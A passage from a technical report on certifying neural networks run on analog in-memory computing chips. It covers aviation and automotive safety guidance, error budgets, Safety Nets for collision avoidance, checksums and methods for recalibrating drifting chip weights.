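A complete proof would have to cover every source of analog error, not only imprecisely stored weights. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) separates errors that occur once, usually during chip setup, from those that recur as the chip runs.

A more practical proof could use the weights measured on each chip after the manufacturer writes them. The ranges would then have to cover only measurement error, read noise and future drift. If this reduced the ranges from 5 to 1 per cent, the monitor's lowest guaranteed score would rise from 0.010 to about 0.12, assuming the measured weights were close to the intended ones. But each chip would need its own proof, which would be valid only until a weight drifted outside its range.

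Any change to the weights would also require a new proof, and the result could be very different. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a verifier to try to prove each network's robustness on 100 images. At one perturbation size, the proof succeeded for 54.3 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

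A manufacturer that fine-tunes a network separately for each analog chip could face a similar problem. Two chips might perform equally well in tests, but a verifier could prove far more about one than the other. Copies of an INT8 network have the same weights, so one proof can cover them all.

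## Carrying test evidence from the design model to the installed device

Engineers usually train and test a neural network on powerful computers and then install it on a smaller device, which may round differently or, if it is analog, hold slightly different weights. The test results apply to the device only if it behaves closely enough like the tested model. Aviation guidance, which is the most detailed on how to show this, lets the installed network deviate from the tested one by a stated amount, so it does not exclude analog hardware in principle. But at least one promising safety method seems to need a device that makes the same mistakes every time, and testing for rare failures takes far less work when one test covers every copy.

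### The W-shaped process

Developers of conventional aircraft software write requirements, trace each one to lines of code, and check that their tests run all the code. These methods work poorly for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight, and that a single test can exercise every neuron.

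Engineers draw the conventional development process as a V. They work down one side from the requirements to the detailed design, then up the other, testing each part against its requirements. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. In the first V of the W, engineers collect data, train the network and test the trained model. In the second, they convert the model for the aircraft's hardware, install it and test it again.

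The second V matters most for the choice of hardware. EASA expects a manufacturer to state in advance how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. The manufacturer must check that the conversion preserved the model's important properties, such as its accuracy, and run the test data again on the installed version. It must also assess how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect the results, unless it verifies all the properties on the aircraft's computer.

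*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes "verification credits", which let engineers count tests of the trained model towards the verification of the installed one, so they don't have to repeat every test. It also warns that installation can introduce errors, for example by storing weights incorrectly or reducing the precision of the arithmetic.

EASA lets a manufacturer use these credits to move an approved model to a new type of computer without collecting new data or training and testing the model again from the start. The manufacturer must still repeat the steps for installing the model and checking the installed version. EASA does not say whether two analog chips of the same design would count as different computers. If they did, the manufacturer would have to repeat these steps for every chip.

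Digital AI processors raise difficulties too. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance adequate for many custom and off-the-shelf chips, but not for graphics processors and other AI accelerators, partly because the timing of their internal operations can vary. Analog accelerators would probably need new guidance as well.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports the objection that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all.

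### Which failures the guidance covers

Aviation assigns each part of a system an assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The strictest is level A.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Covered by EASA's initial guidance for aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to some of the people on board | No |
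| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Yes |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | Yes |

EASA excludes levels A and B because it has little experience with machine learning and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It therefore offers no route yet to approving any neural network, digital or analog, for the most critical functions.

An international committee is writing an aircraft standard with the same limits, which EUROCAE and SAE International are publishing jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, the first edition is limited to level C and below, and to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

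The standard is still a draft. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting on 7 December. The target has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version, an older EUROCAE page gave the end of 2025, and the committee's slides gave June 2026.

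EASA is also revising its guidance. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which covers more autonomous systems and more types of AI, and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

The committee's slides on the draft standard classify an installed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect, and the supporting hardware, such as graphics processors and memory, as "random hardware". In an analog chip, the weights are part of the hardware, so they don't fit neatly into either category.

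The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects, including an agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the final decision, so it needs only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the product that flies. This concern is more pressing for analog chips, because even a perfect development process cannot give every chip the same weights.

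### Four levels of replication

Manufacturers need a precise description of the trained model before they can copy it to an aircraft. The file that comes out of training is not ideal, because it contains details that only matter for training and may leave others to the software that runs it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail for such a description:

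- Level 0 gives only the mathematics, such as y = Wx, and assumes exact numbers.
- Level 1 adds the number format, such as FP32 or INT8, and what happens when a result is too large for it. In INT8, for example, the description must say what 127 + 1 gives.
- Level 2 adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the method for approximating functions such as exponentials.
- Level 3 adds how the hardware carries out each operation and rounds the result. At this level, the installed model's outputs match the trained model's bit for bit.

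Each level removes a source of deviation. Level 2 specifies the order of addition, which changed the result of 7 + 4 − 5 in the earlier example. But two chips can follow the same order and still produce different results. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third with a single rounding at the end, while others round after each operation. A compiler can also change the result by moving a number from the processor to memory, where it may be stored in fewer bits.

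Test results are easiest to reuse when the installed device matches the design model bit for bit, but Valot and colleagues think this would take a great deal of effort. Manufacturers would have to work out exactly how the training software does its arithmetic, and repeat the work for each new version. ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, isn't detailed enough to ensure an exact match. It describes the mathematics, with some gaps, but doesn't fully define what happens when a number is out of range.

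An analog array can implement the mathematics at level 0, but it cannot match the higher levels exactly, because a conductance has no fixed rounding rule. If regulators required a level 3 match, analog hardware could not qualify.

### An error budget in the model's own units

Valot and colleagues propose a less demanding test. Suppose f(x) is the correct answer for an input x, f₁(x) is the trained model's answer and f₂(x) is the installed model's. The installed model's error can't be larger than the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models:

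|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|.

If the requirement allows an error of up to R, and the trained model's largest measured error is E, then the installed model may deviate from the trained one by up to

R − E.

The error budget is the largest permitted error, R, minus the trained model's largest error, E. For example, if a model estimates an aircraft's weight on a scale from 0 to 1, with R = 0.10 and E = 0.07, the budget is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03.

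| Installed version | Largest deviation from trained model | Largest possible error | Within the limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Floating-point copy | 0.00001 | 0.07001 | Yes |
| Analog copy | 0.02 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Analog copy after further drift | 0.04 | 0.11 | Not guaranteed |

The floating-point copy uses one three-thousandth of the budget and the analog copy uses two thirds. Both pass, so the rule allows analog hardware as long as its deviation stays within the budget. The last copy might still meet the requirement, because its hardware error could partly cancel the model's error, but the manufacturer can no longer use the earlier tests to show this.

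Training a more accurate model can make analog hardware easier to approve, because the hardware can then deviate more from the model and still pass. If E were 0.09, the budget would be only 0.01, and the first analog copy would no longer pass. If E were 0.10, only an exact copy would pass.

The 0.02 in the table must be the largest deviation, not a typical one. If a chip's deviations follow a bell curve and are typically 0.02, about 13 per cent of its outputs will deviate by more than 0.03. To keep this share below 1 in 10,000, the typical deviation would have to be under about 0.008.

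For a classifier, the budget depends on how many correct answers a small deviation could reverse. Suppose a model classifies 9,600 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a deviation of 0.02 could reverse 150 of those answers. The installed model's accuracy on these images could then fall to 94.5 per cent, which would meet a requirement of 94 per cent but not one of 95. Valot and colleagues propose repeating this calculation for many sizes of deviation to find the largest at which the model still meets the requirement.

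Engineers can check how far the device deviates from the trained model without knowing the correct answers, so one team can measure the model's accuracy and another can measure this deviation.

### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues applied the method to two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements at each of 16 points in time, and the other calculates the loads on the aircraft. The researchers trained both networks in FP32, converted them to C code, and ran them on an embedded processor. They also ran versions with other number formats on an Intel server.

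Each model had to meet several requirements, and the strictest one determined its budget for hardware errors. The weight estimator's strictest requirement was to explain at least 83 per cent of the variation in the correct answers. It explained 84.1 per cent, which left little room for such errors. The final budgets were 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load model.

| Number format | Weight estimator: largest deviation | Load model: largest deviation |
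|---|---|---|
| FP32, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| BF16, a coarser 16-bit floating-point format | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

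The FP32 versions on the embedded processor deviated by less than a ten-thousandth of their budgets, so they did not need to match the trained models bit for bit. Two of the load model's results look inconsistent, because a deviation of 0.01 should be within a budget of 0.015. The researchers may have truncated larger deviations to one digit.

The budget for the weight estimator also assumes that the hardware's deviations are unrelated to the model's own errors. The formula therefore uses the model's average error with positive and negative errors cancelling, which is 0.017. In the worst case, every deviation would make an existing error larger, and the formula would have to use the average size of the errors, 0.053. The budget would then shrink to about 0.003. The FP32 version would still pass easily, but the FP16 version would be right at the limit.

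None of these versions was analog, but without correction an analog version would probably exceed both budgets by a wide margin. Rounding a weight to a 10-bit integer typically changes it by no more than about 0.1 per cent of the largest weight, and both 10-bit versions failed. The resistive memory described earlier had typical errors of about 3 per cent after a day. A manufacturer could still use the method for a model that exceeded its requirements by a larger margin.

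The deviations in the table are the largest that the researchers observed on 4,288 test inputs for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load model. Other inputs could produce larger deviations. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could either prove a limit on the deviation for all inputs, which would involve the difficulties of formal proofs, or estimate how often the deviation exceeds the budget.

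### A stored list of the network's mistakes

For some tasks, engineers can list every possible input and correct every mistake in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) show how to do this for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

A collision avoidance system advises pilots how to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. One new system, ACAS X, works out the best advice for each situation in advance and stores it in a table. The original data take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a greatly reduced version would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes.

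A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A Safety Net is a network together with a smaller table of every input on which the network is wrong. When the aircraft needs advice, the system

1. rounds the current situation to the nearest input in the original table,
2. looks for this input in the list of mistakes and gives the stored answer if it is there, and
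3. otherwise uses the network's answer.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and the other for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every input and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
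| Inputs the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A MiB is about a million bytes, so both systems would fit on current aircraft computers. The network's accuracy affects only the size of the system, because a large enough table of mistakes can correct even a poor network on every listed input.

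The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. A real situation usually falls between them, and rounding it to the nearest one may give different advice from the original system, which interpolates between entries. The simplified versions also leave a lot out. The one for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, each of its tables would have over 20,000 times as many inputs. The Safety Net will also reproduce any bad advice in the original table.

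The method also seems to require repeatable hardware, although this is an inference from how it works, not a finding by Christensen and colleagues. The list contains the mistakes the network made during the check. If the installed device makes a mistake on a different input, that input won't be in the list and the system will give the wrong advice.

The nine networks for climbs and descents have about 36.5 million inputs, and the system relies on the networks for about 35.7 million of them. If an analog chip changed the network's answer for 1 in 10,000 of these, it would give wrong advice for about 3,600 inputs. Different rounding on a digital chip could cause the same problem where two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores. The manufacturer would therefore have to check every input using the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer. It would have to do this only once, because every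 copy using that arithmetic would make the same mistakes.

A manufacturer could make a separate list for each analog chip. Running all 36.5 million inputs would take about half an hour on the researchers' workstation. But the list could become outdated as the chip drifted, and read noise could change a close answer from one second to the next. The manufacturer could instead store the answer to every input where the permitted deviation might change the network's choice. If each score can be off by up to 0.02, these are the inputs whose top two scores are less than 0.04 apart. This table would be larger, but it would work for every chip that stayed within the tolerance.

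### How many tests a rare failure takes

Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers test a sample. If n independent tests produce no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for one repeatable design | Tests for 1,000 chips, each tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 30 million |
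| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 3 trillion |

These numbers hold only if no test fails. With one failure, the limit rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests. EASA warns that engineers who change the model after a failure may need new test data, since they have used the old data to improve the model.

The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in less than 17 minutes, but they all show the same flight in the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests. Even if the 4,288 inputs for the helicopter weight estimator were independent, they could show only that the deviation exceeds its budget on fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs.

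A familiar target in aviation is usually one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Repeatable hardware does not solve this problem, which is one reason regulators also rely on analysis, backups and control of the development process.

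Hardware deviations are easier to test than the model's accuracy. A workstation could run 3 billion inputs through a network as small as the one for climbs and descents in about 39 hours. The manufacturer could do this once for the whole design on repeatable hardware, but would have to do it for every analog chip, and a chip could drift noticeably before its test was finished.

Manufacturers could save time by spreading the tests over many analog chips, for example by running 30 tests on each of 1,000. If none failed, this would support a low average failure rate but provide little evidence about the worst chip. A chip that fails 1 time in 100 has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 30 tests. The fleet average could still be well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 while the people flying with that chip faced a risk 100 times the limit.

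Using the error budget is more practical because a manufacturer can test the trained model's accuracy once, on 30,000 cases with known answers, and then check only whether each analog chip stays within the permitted deviation. But each chip still needs its own check, and the result applies only to the chip age and operating conditions tested.

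## Whether checks, recalibration and limits on use are enough

Kiener and colleagues would allow analog hardware in critical uses if operators check and recalibrate it often and limit where and how people use it. Checks are best at finding large, sudden errors. Recalibration removes slow changes that many cells share, and limits on use can keep small errors from changing a decision. Experiments and simulations have shown that these safeguards preserve average accuracy well, but not yet that they achieve the very low failure rates critical uses need. A September 2026 method that lets an analog chip decline doubtful cases comes with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee allows up to one wrong answer in ten and no longer holds once the chip drifts.

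### Test inputs with known answers

The simplest check is to store a few inputs with their exact scores, run them on the chip and compare the results. For the two-weight bedside monitor, a heart-rate input of 1 and an oxygen input of 0 should give 0.5, and a heart-rate input of 0 and an oxygen input of 1 should give −0.4. Chip A gives 0.485 and −0.412. It fails the test if the monitor accepts deviations of up to 0.01. If the limit is 0.02, chip A passes but still misses the second patient's alarm.

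The choice of test inputs matters too. If the monitor checked only that the alarm sounds for the first patient, whose exact score is 0.16, chip A would pass. Inputs close to the alarm threshold reveal much more, but a large network has too many of them to store. A few test inputs can therefore reveal a widespread error, such as one caused by overheating, but may miss a stuck cell that matters only for unusual inputs.

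Test inputs also interrupt normal work, so a device runs them at intervals. With hourly tests, a lasting fault stays hidden for half an hour on average, and an error that lasts a second is almost always missed. Köhler and Bertsche, in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*, derive a way to include the gaps between tests when calculating failure rates for the vehicle standard ISO 26262.

### A worked checksum

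A checksum can test every calculation while the device is working. Parrini, Soliman and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations*, a paper from the car-parts maker Bosch and several research institutes, add a column to the memory array. In each row, the extra cells hold the sum of the weights in the other columns. In exact arithmetic,

Σᵢ Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ = Σₖ xₖ(Σᵢ wₖᵢ),

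where xₖ is the input to row k and wₖᵢ is the weight in row k and column i. The outputs of the ordinary columns must therefore add up to the output of the checksum column.

Suppose the monitor has three columns, the first of which computes the alarm score:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Checksum column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Oxygen weight | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
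| Output for inputs 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The first three outputs add up to 0.78, as they should. If the weight of 0.5 gets stuck at zero, column 1 gives −0.24 and the alarm does not go off. But the three outputs now add up to 0.38, and the difference of 0.40 shows the fault.

The check misses errors that cancel, such as +0.1 in column 1 and −0.1 in column 2. It also misses errors that every column shares. If heat or drift lowers all the conductances by 10 per cent, the ordinary columns add up to 0.702, and the checksum column also gives 0.702.

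*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless argues that a few checksum columns per array can catch drift that develops after calibration. They can catch shared drift only if the expected sum comes from a source that does not drift. A digital circuit could store the two checksum weights and compute the expected sum of 0.78, which would expose the drop to 0.702. For an array with 512 columns, the circuit would need only about 0.2 per cent as many multiplications as the array performs.

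Parrini and colleagues use a second set of checksums that runs across several arrays. One set identifies the faulty array and the other the faulty column, so the chip can add the missing amount back. If errors affect several columns in several arrays, the chip repeats the calculation, which helps only if the errors were temporary.

They tested the method by adding random errors to simulated image classifiers with 4-bit weights. The table gives the results for one classifier on two types of memory, with accuracy shown as a percentage of its original value.

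| Bits protected in each weight | Ferroelectric memory: errors detected | Accuracy kept | Resistive memory: errors detected | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5% | – | 64.1% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 95.8% |

Protecting three bits keeps more than 91 per cent of the accuracy, although a quarter or more of the errors go undetected. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a check detects errors. Full protection needs 112 to 225 per cent more memory cells, depending on how many arrays share a checksum. Running three copies and taking a majority vote needs 200 per cent more cells, and on ferroelectric memory it kept only 15.2 per cent of the accuracy.

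Each cell in these simulations stores a single bit, so the correct sums are whole numbers and the chip can require an exact match. If each cell stores an entire weight, as in most of the analog designs described earlier, the two sides of the checksum will differ slightly even when nothing is wrong.

### False alarms and missed faults

The permitted difference determines how many faults the check misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose normal read noise makes the two sides of the monitor's checksum differ by a random amount, typically 0.02, that follows a bell curve. The monitor runs once a second, and a momentary fault changes one column's output by 0.08.

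| Permitted difference | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 3,900 a day | 98% |
| 0.06 | about 230 a day | 84% |
| 0.08 | about 5 a day | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1 every 20 days | 16% |

If the fault lasts, the monitor has another chance to catch it every second. Even at the loosest setting, the probability of detection rises from 16 to 82 per cent within ten seconds. But repeating the check does not help with write errors, which stay the same from one reading to the next.

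Analog error-correcting codes extend the checksum idea to several large errors at once. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits for such codes, δ and Δ. The code ignores ordinary errors up to size δ. It must find any isolated error larger than Δ, provided there are not too many of them, but may miss smaller isolated errors.

The example uses the simplest code, which stores 12 copies of one number. The true value is 0, δ is 1 and Δ is 4, and the code can locate up to five isolated errors.

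- If four copies are off by 5, 4.5, 2.6 and 2, the decoder flags the first three but not the last.
- If six copies have large errors, it reports that something is wrong but cannot locate the errors.
- If seven copies are off by 5 and the other five by 3, every copy lies within 1 of the value 4. The decoder finds no errors, although all 12 copies are wrong.

A hot day or ordinary drift could cause a shared shift like the one in the last case. More copies on the same chip would not help if they shifted too. There is also a theoretical limit to how small an isolated error a code can reliably detect. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) derives such limits for codes that look for a single large error.

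### Fault-detection targets for vehicles

One of the main measures ISO 26262 provides for judging these checks is diagnostic coverage, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as the proportion of a component's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) says that diagnostic coverage often determines whether a design meets its ASIL, or safety level.

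The standard sets targets for the hardware as a whole. One covers the share of the failure rate that comes from faults that cannot directly cause a dangerous failure, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism controls them. Another covers latent faults, which do no harm until a second fault occurs.

| Safety level | Single faults harmless or controlled | Latent faults harmless or revealed | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
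|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | fewer than 100 |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | fewer than 100 |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | fewer than 10 |

Functions that affect steering and braking require ASIL D, according to Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs*.

The Bosch checksums look promising against these percentages, but the figures are not directly comparable. With full protection, the checksums detected 99.9 per cent of the errors on ferroelectric memory, above the 99 per cent target for ASIL D. On resistive memory, they detected 96.7 per cent, just short of the target for ASIL C. The standard's targets apply to hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, while Parrini and colleagues counted wrong column outputs, many of which would not affect the classifier's answer.

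A high detection rate is much more reassuring when errors are rare. If a chip produced 1,000 wrong column outputs a second, a check that caught 99.94 per cent of them would still miss one about every two seconds.

It is less clear whether drift counts as a fault. *Applying ISO 26262 to Power Management in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) lists component drift among the commonly accepted failure modes in this type of analysis. In *Diagnostic Coverage Evaluation Method for Analog Circuits*, Inada, Hirotsu and colleagues (2015) noted that nobody had worked out how to calculate coverage for drift. They proposed dividing its possible effects into safe, dangerous but detectable, and dangerous and undetectable regions, and calculating each region's share from its relative size.

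Suppose drift can change the monitor's score by any amount up to 0.10, with every amount equally likely. Changes below 0.015 are within the tolerance, and the checksum detects changes above 0.05. Then 15 per cent of changes are safe, 50 per cent are detectable, and the remaining 35 per cent are dangerous and undetectable. The share that is harmless or controlled is therefore 65 per cent, far below even the ASIL B target. A tighter check would detect more of the dangerous changes but would raise more false alarms.

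This method suits a resistor that occasionally drifts out of range. In analog memory, where every cell drifts, a manufacturer can count only drift beyond the expected amount as a random fault.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, does not settle the question. Its published scope covers risks from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" (ISO, 2024). It does not mention drift, which could fit any of these categories. Expected drift that lowers accuracy resembles an output insufficiency, while a cell that drifts abnormally resembles a random hardware error.

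BSI, the British standards body, gives a worked example of the document's use for a system that recognises traffic signs. In it, BSI assumes that engineers deal separately with random hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer that runs the model. This assumption is reasonable for a digital chip but harder to justify for an analog one, because the weights are part of the hardware. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026.

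### Correcting drift with a single number

Drift weakens the signals in a network. If both weights in the two-weight monitor shrank by the same proportion, its decision would not change, because a score of 0.16 that shrinks to 0.13 is still above zero. But a deep network compares each layer's signals with fixed values learned in training, and the weakened signals no longer match those values.

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues measured how conductance loss in an IBM chip affects the accuracy of an image classifier. They wrote all 361,722 of the classifier's weights into the chip's phase-change memory, read them back repeatedly for a day, and simulated the rest of the network in software. The classifier started at 93.75 per cent accuracy. Without correction, its accuracy fell within about 1,000 seconds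 to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among the ten classes. The memory cells would have lost only about 20 per cent of their conductance in that time.

A single correction factor for each array prevented this collapse. The chip measures the total current from some of its columns at a fixed voltage and compares it with the original total. If the current has fallen from 80 to 64 µA, the chip multiplies that array's outputs by 80/64, or 1.25. With this correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6 per cent for the whole day.

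The method needs no test images, only one stored measurement per array, but it cannot correct differences between cells. A fault in the measurement is worse, because it affects all of the array's outputs. If the chip wrongly measured 40 µA, it would double them.

### Renewing each column's average

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which adjusts each column's output, y, to

z = γ(y − μ)/σ + β,

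where μ and σ are the output's average and typical spread during training, and γ and β are numbers that the network learned. Engineers can correct for drift by measuring μ and σ again and leaving the rest unchanged.

Suppose a column's outputs had an average (μ) of 0.20 and a spread (σ) of 0.10 in training, and drift has reduced both by a fifth. An output y that should be 0.30 is now 0.24. With the training average and spread, (y − μ)/σ is 0.4 instead of the correct 1.0. Updating the average to 0.16 and the spread to 0.08 brings it back to 1.0.

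On the IBM chip's weights, this method kept accuracy above 93.5 per cent for a day, 0.9 points higher than with the single factor. Joshi and colleagues projected that the advantage would grow to 1.8 points after a year. The advantage was 7 points for a larger simulated classifier. The chip runs the calibration while idle, using 2,600 stored images for the smaller classifier and 1,300 for the larger one. The same procedure could also correct for temperature changes.

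The images used for recalibration have to resemble those used to compute the original averages. If a hospital recalibrated a monitor with data from its recent patients, a week of unusually ill patients would change the averages, and the recalibration would remove this change as if it were drift. A fixed set of stored cases avoids this problem but takes up memory.

A device also has to repeat the calibration. In simulations of the ResNet-50 classifier, Karfakis and Gupta renewed the averages once, a second after writing the weights. Five days later, accuracy was 7.2 per cent with phase-change memory and 42.7 per cent with resistive memory, compared with 76.1 per cent for exact computation. When they renewed the averages just before testing, accuracy was much higher, but still 5.2 and 13.5 points below that of their own centring and rotation method.

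Renewing the averages may not be enough on its own. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) studied floating-gate memory, which stores each weight as trapped electric charge, much as a flash drive stores data. As the charge leaks away, the current rises. The researchers measured cells for 60 days at room temperature and used the results to simulate two image classifiers.

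| Days since writing | First classifier (93.7% exact): averages renewed | Averages renewed and voltage adjusted | Second classifier (82.1% exact): averages renewed | Averages renewed and voltage adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% | 45.9% | 78.3% |

Adjusting the read voltage removes most of the shared change, and renewing the averages reduces the effect of the remaining differences. Brazzini and colleagues call the final accuracy extremely close to the original, but the second classifier's error rate rose from 17.9 to 21.7 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. That increase might not matter in a photo app, but it could account for all the errors a medical device is allowed.

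### Corrections chosen by a clock

Dong and colleagues avoid stored images altogether. Their method, VeRA+, leaves the analog weights alone and has a small digital circuit add a correction to each layer's output:

correction = b ⊙ (B(d ⊙ (Ax))),

where x is the layer's input and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A and B are fixed tables of random numbers that all layers share. Only b and d, two short lists for each layer, depend on the age of the chip.

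The manufacturer trains these lists before sale by simulating chips of increasing age. The simulation starts at one second and multiplies the age by 1.5 at each step, so it takes about 48 steps to reach ten years. At each step, the manufacturer checks whether accuracy could fall below a set limit, allowing for variation between chips, and trains new lists only if it could. Keeping accuracy within 2.5 per cent of the original took 11 sets of lists over ten years. Allowing a 5 per cent drop reduced this to five.

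In simulations, a small classifier's accuracy fell over ten years from 68.8 to 9.1 per cent without correction, and to 66.9 per cent with it. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 0.1 per cent without correction, and to 70.3 per cent with it. For another small classifier, all the lists and tables took up 5.15 kilobytes, while renewing the averages would require 7.5 megabytes of stored images. The corrections added an estimated 4.5 per cent to the energy used.

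The chip selects its lists by the time since writing, not by measuring its own errors. If a summer in a hot car made it drift faster than expected, it would keep using lists meant for a chip that had drifted less. The lists also have to work for many chips, so they can't correct the random errors of a particular one.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on real hardware after one week. They wrote a small classifier into five resistive arrays and read back every weight. The correction restored accuracy to nearly its original level. The ten-year results rely on a mathematical model of drift.

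### Rewriting the weights

Rewriting an array removes the accumulated drift, but rewriting more often helps only modestly because drift is fastest just after writing. In the resistive cells described earlier, the typical spread in conductance is 0.89 µS after a day and 1.14 µS after a year. Rewriting the cells every day instead of every year would reduce the largest spread reached between writes by only about 22 per cent and require 365 times as many writes. Dong and colleagues note that resistive memory is slow to write and wears out.

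Rewriting also gives every cell a new random error. A chip that passed its tests before rewriting may afterwards miss alarms for different patients than it did before, so engineers have to test it again.

| Method | Accuracy over time | What the device needs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, phase-change memory | 93.75% to about 10% in 1,000 seconds | Nothing | – |
| One factor per array | Above 92.6% for a day | One stored measurement per array | Before each test |
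| Renewed averages | Above 93.5% for a day | 2,600 stored images | Before each test |
| Renewed averages and read voltage | 93.7% to 91.4% in 60 days, simulated | Calibration images and adjustable voltage | At each age tested |
| VeRA+ | 92.2% to 92.0% in ten years, simulated | 5.15 kilobytes and a clock | 11 sets over ten years |

These figures come from different networks and types of memory, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do show that a recalibrated chip can maintain its average accuracy for much longer than an uncorrected one. None of them shows how many individual decisions changed.

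### A chip that declines doubtful cases

A device can also limit its own use by giving a result only when its confidence is high. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden designed RACE-AIMC to choose one analog chip from a group, use it for clear cases and send the rest to a digital circuit.

They simulated six chips, from a mild one with little noise to a harsh one with much more noise and 25 times as many stuck cells. The task was to sort small photographs into ten classes. Digital circuits ran all but the last two layers, so the analog chip did less than a tenth of the network's multiplications.

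The researchers prepared the system with 10,000 photographs that they had not used for training:

1. With 3,000 photographs, they measured how far each chip's scores differed on average from the exact ones, and subtracted the difference.
2. With another 2,000, they set a confidence threshold for each chip and selected the chip that answered the most cases per unit of energy.
3. With the remaining 5,000, they tested the selected chip once, without changing anything afterwards.

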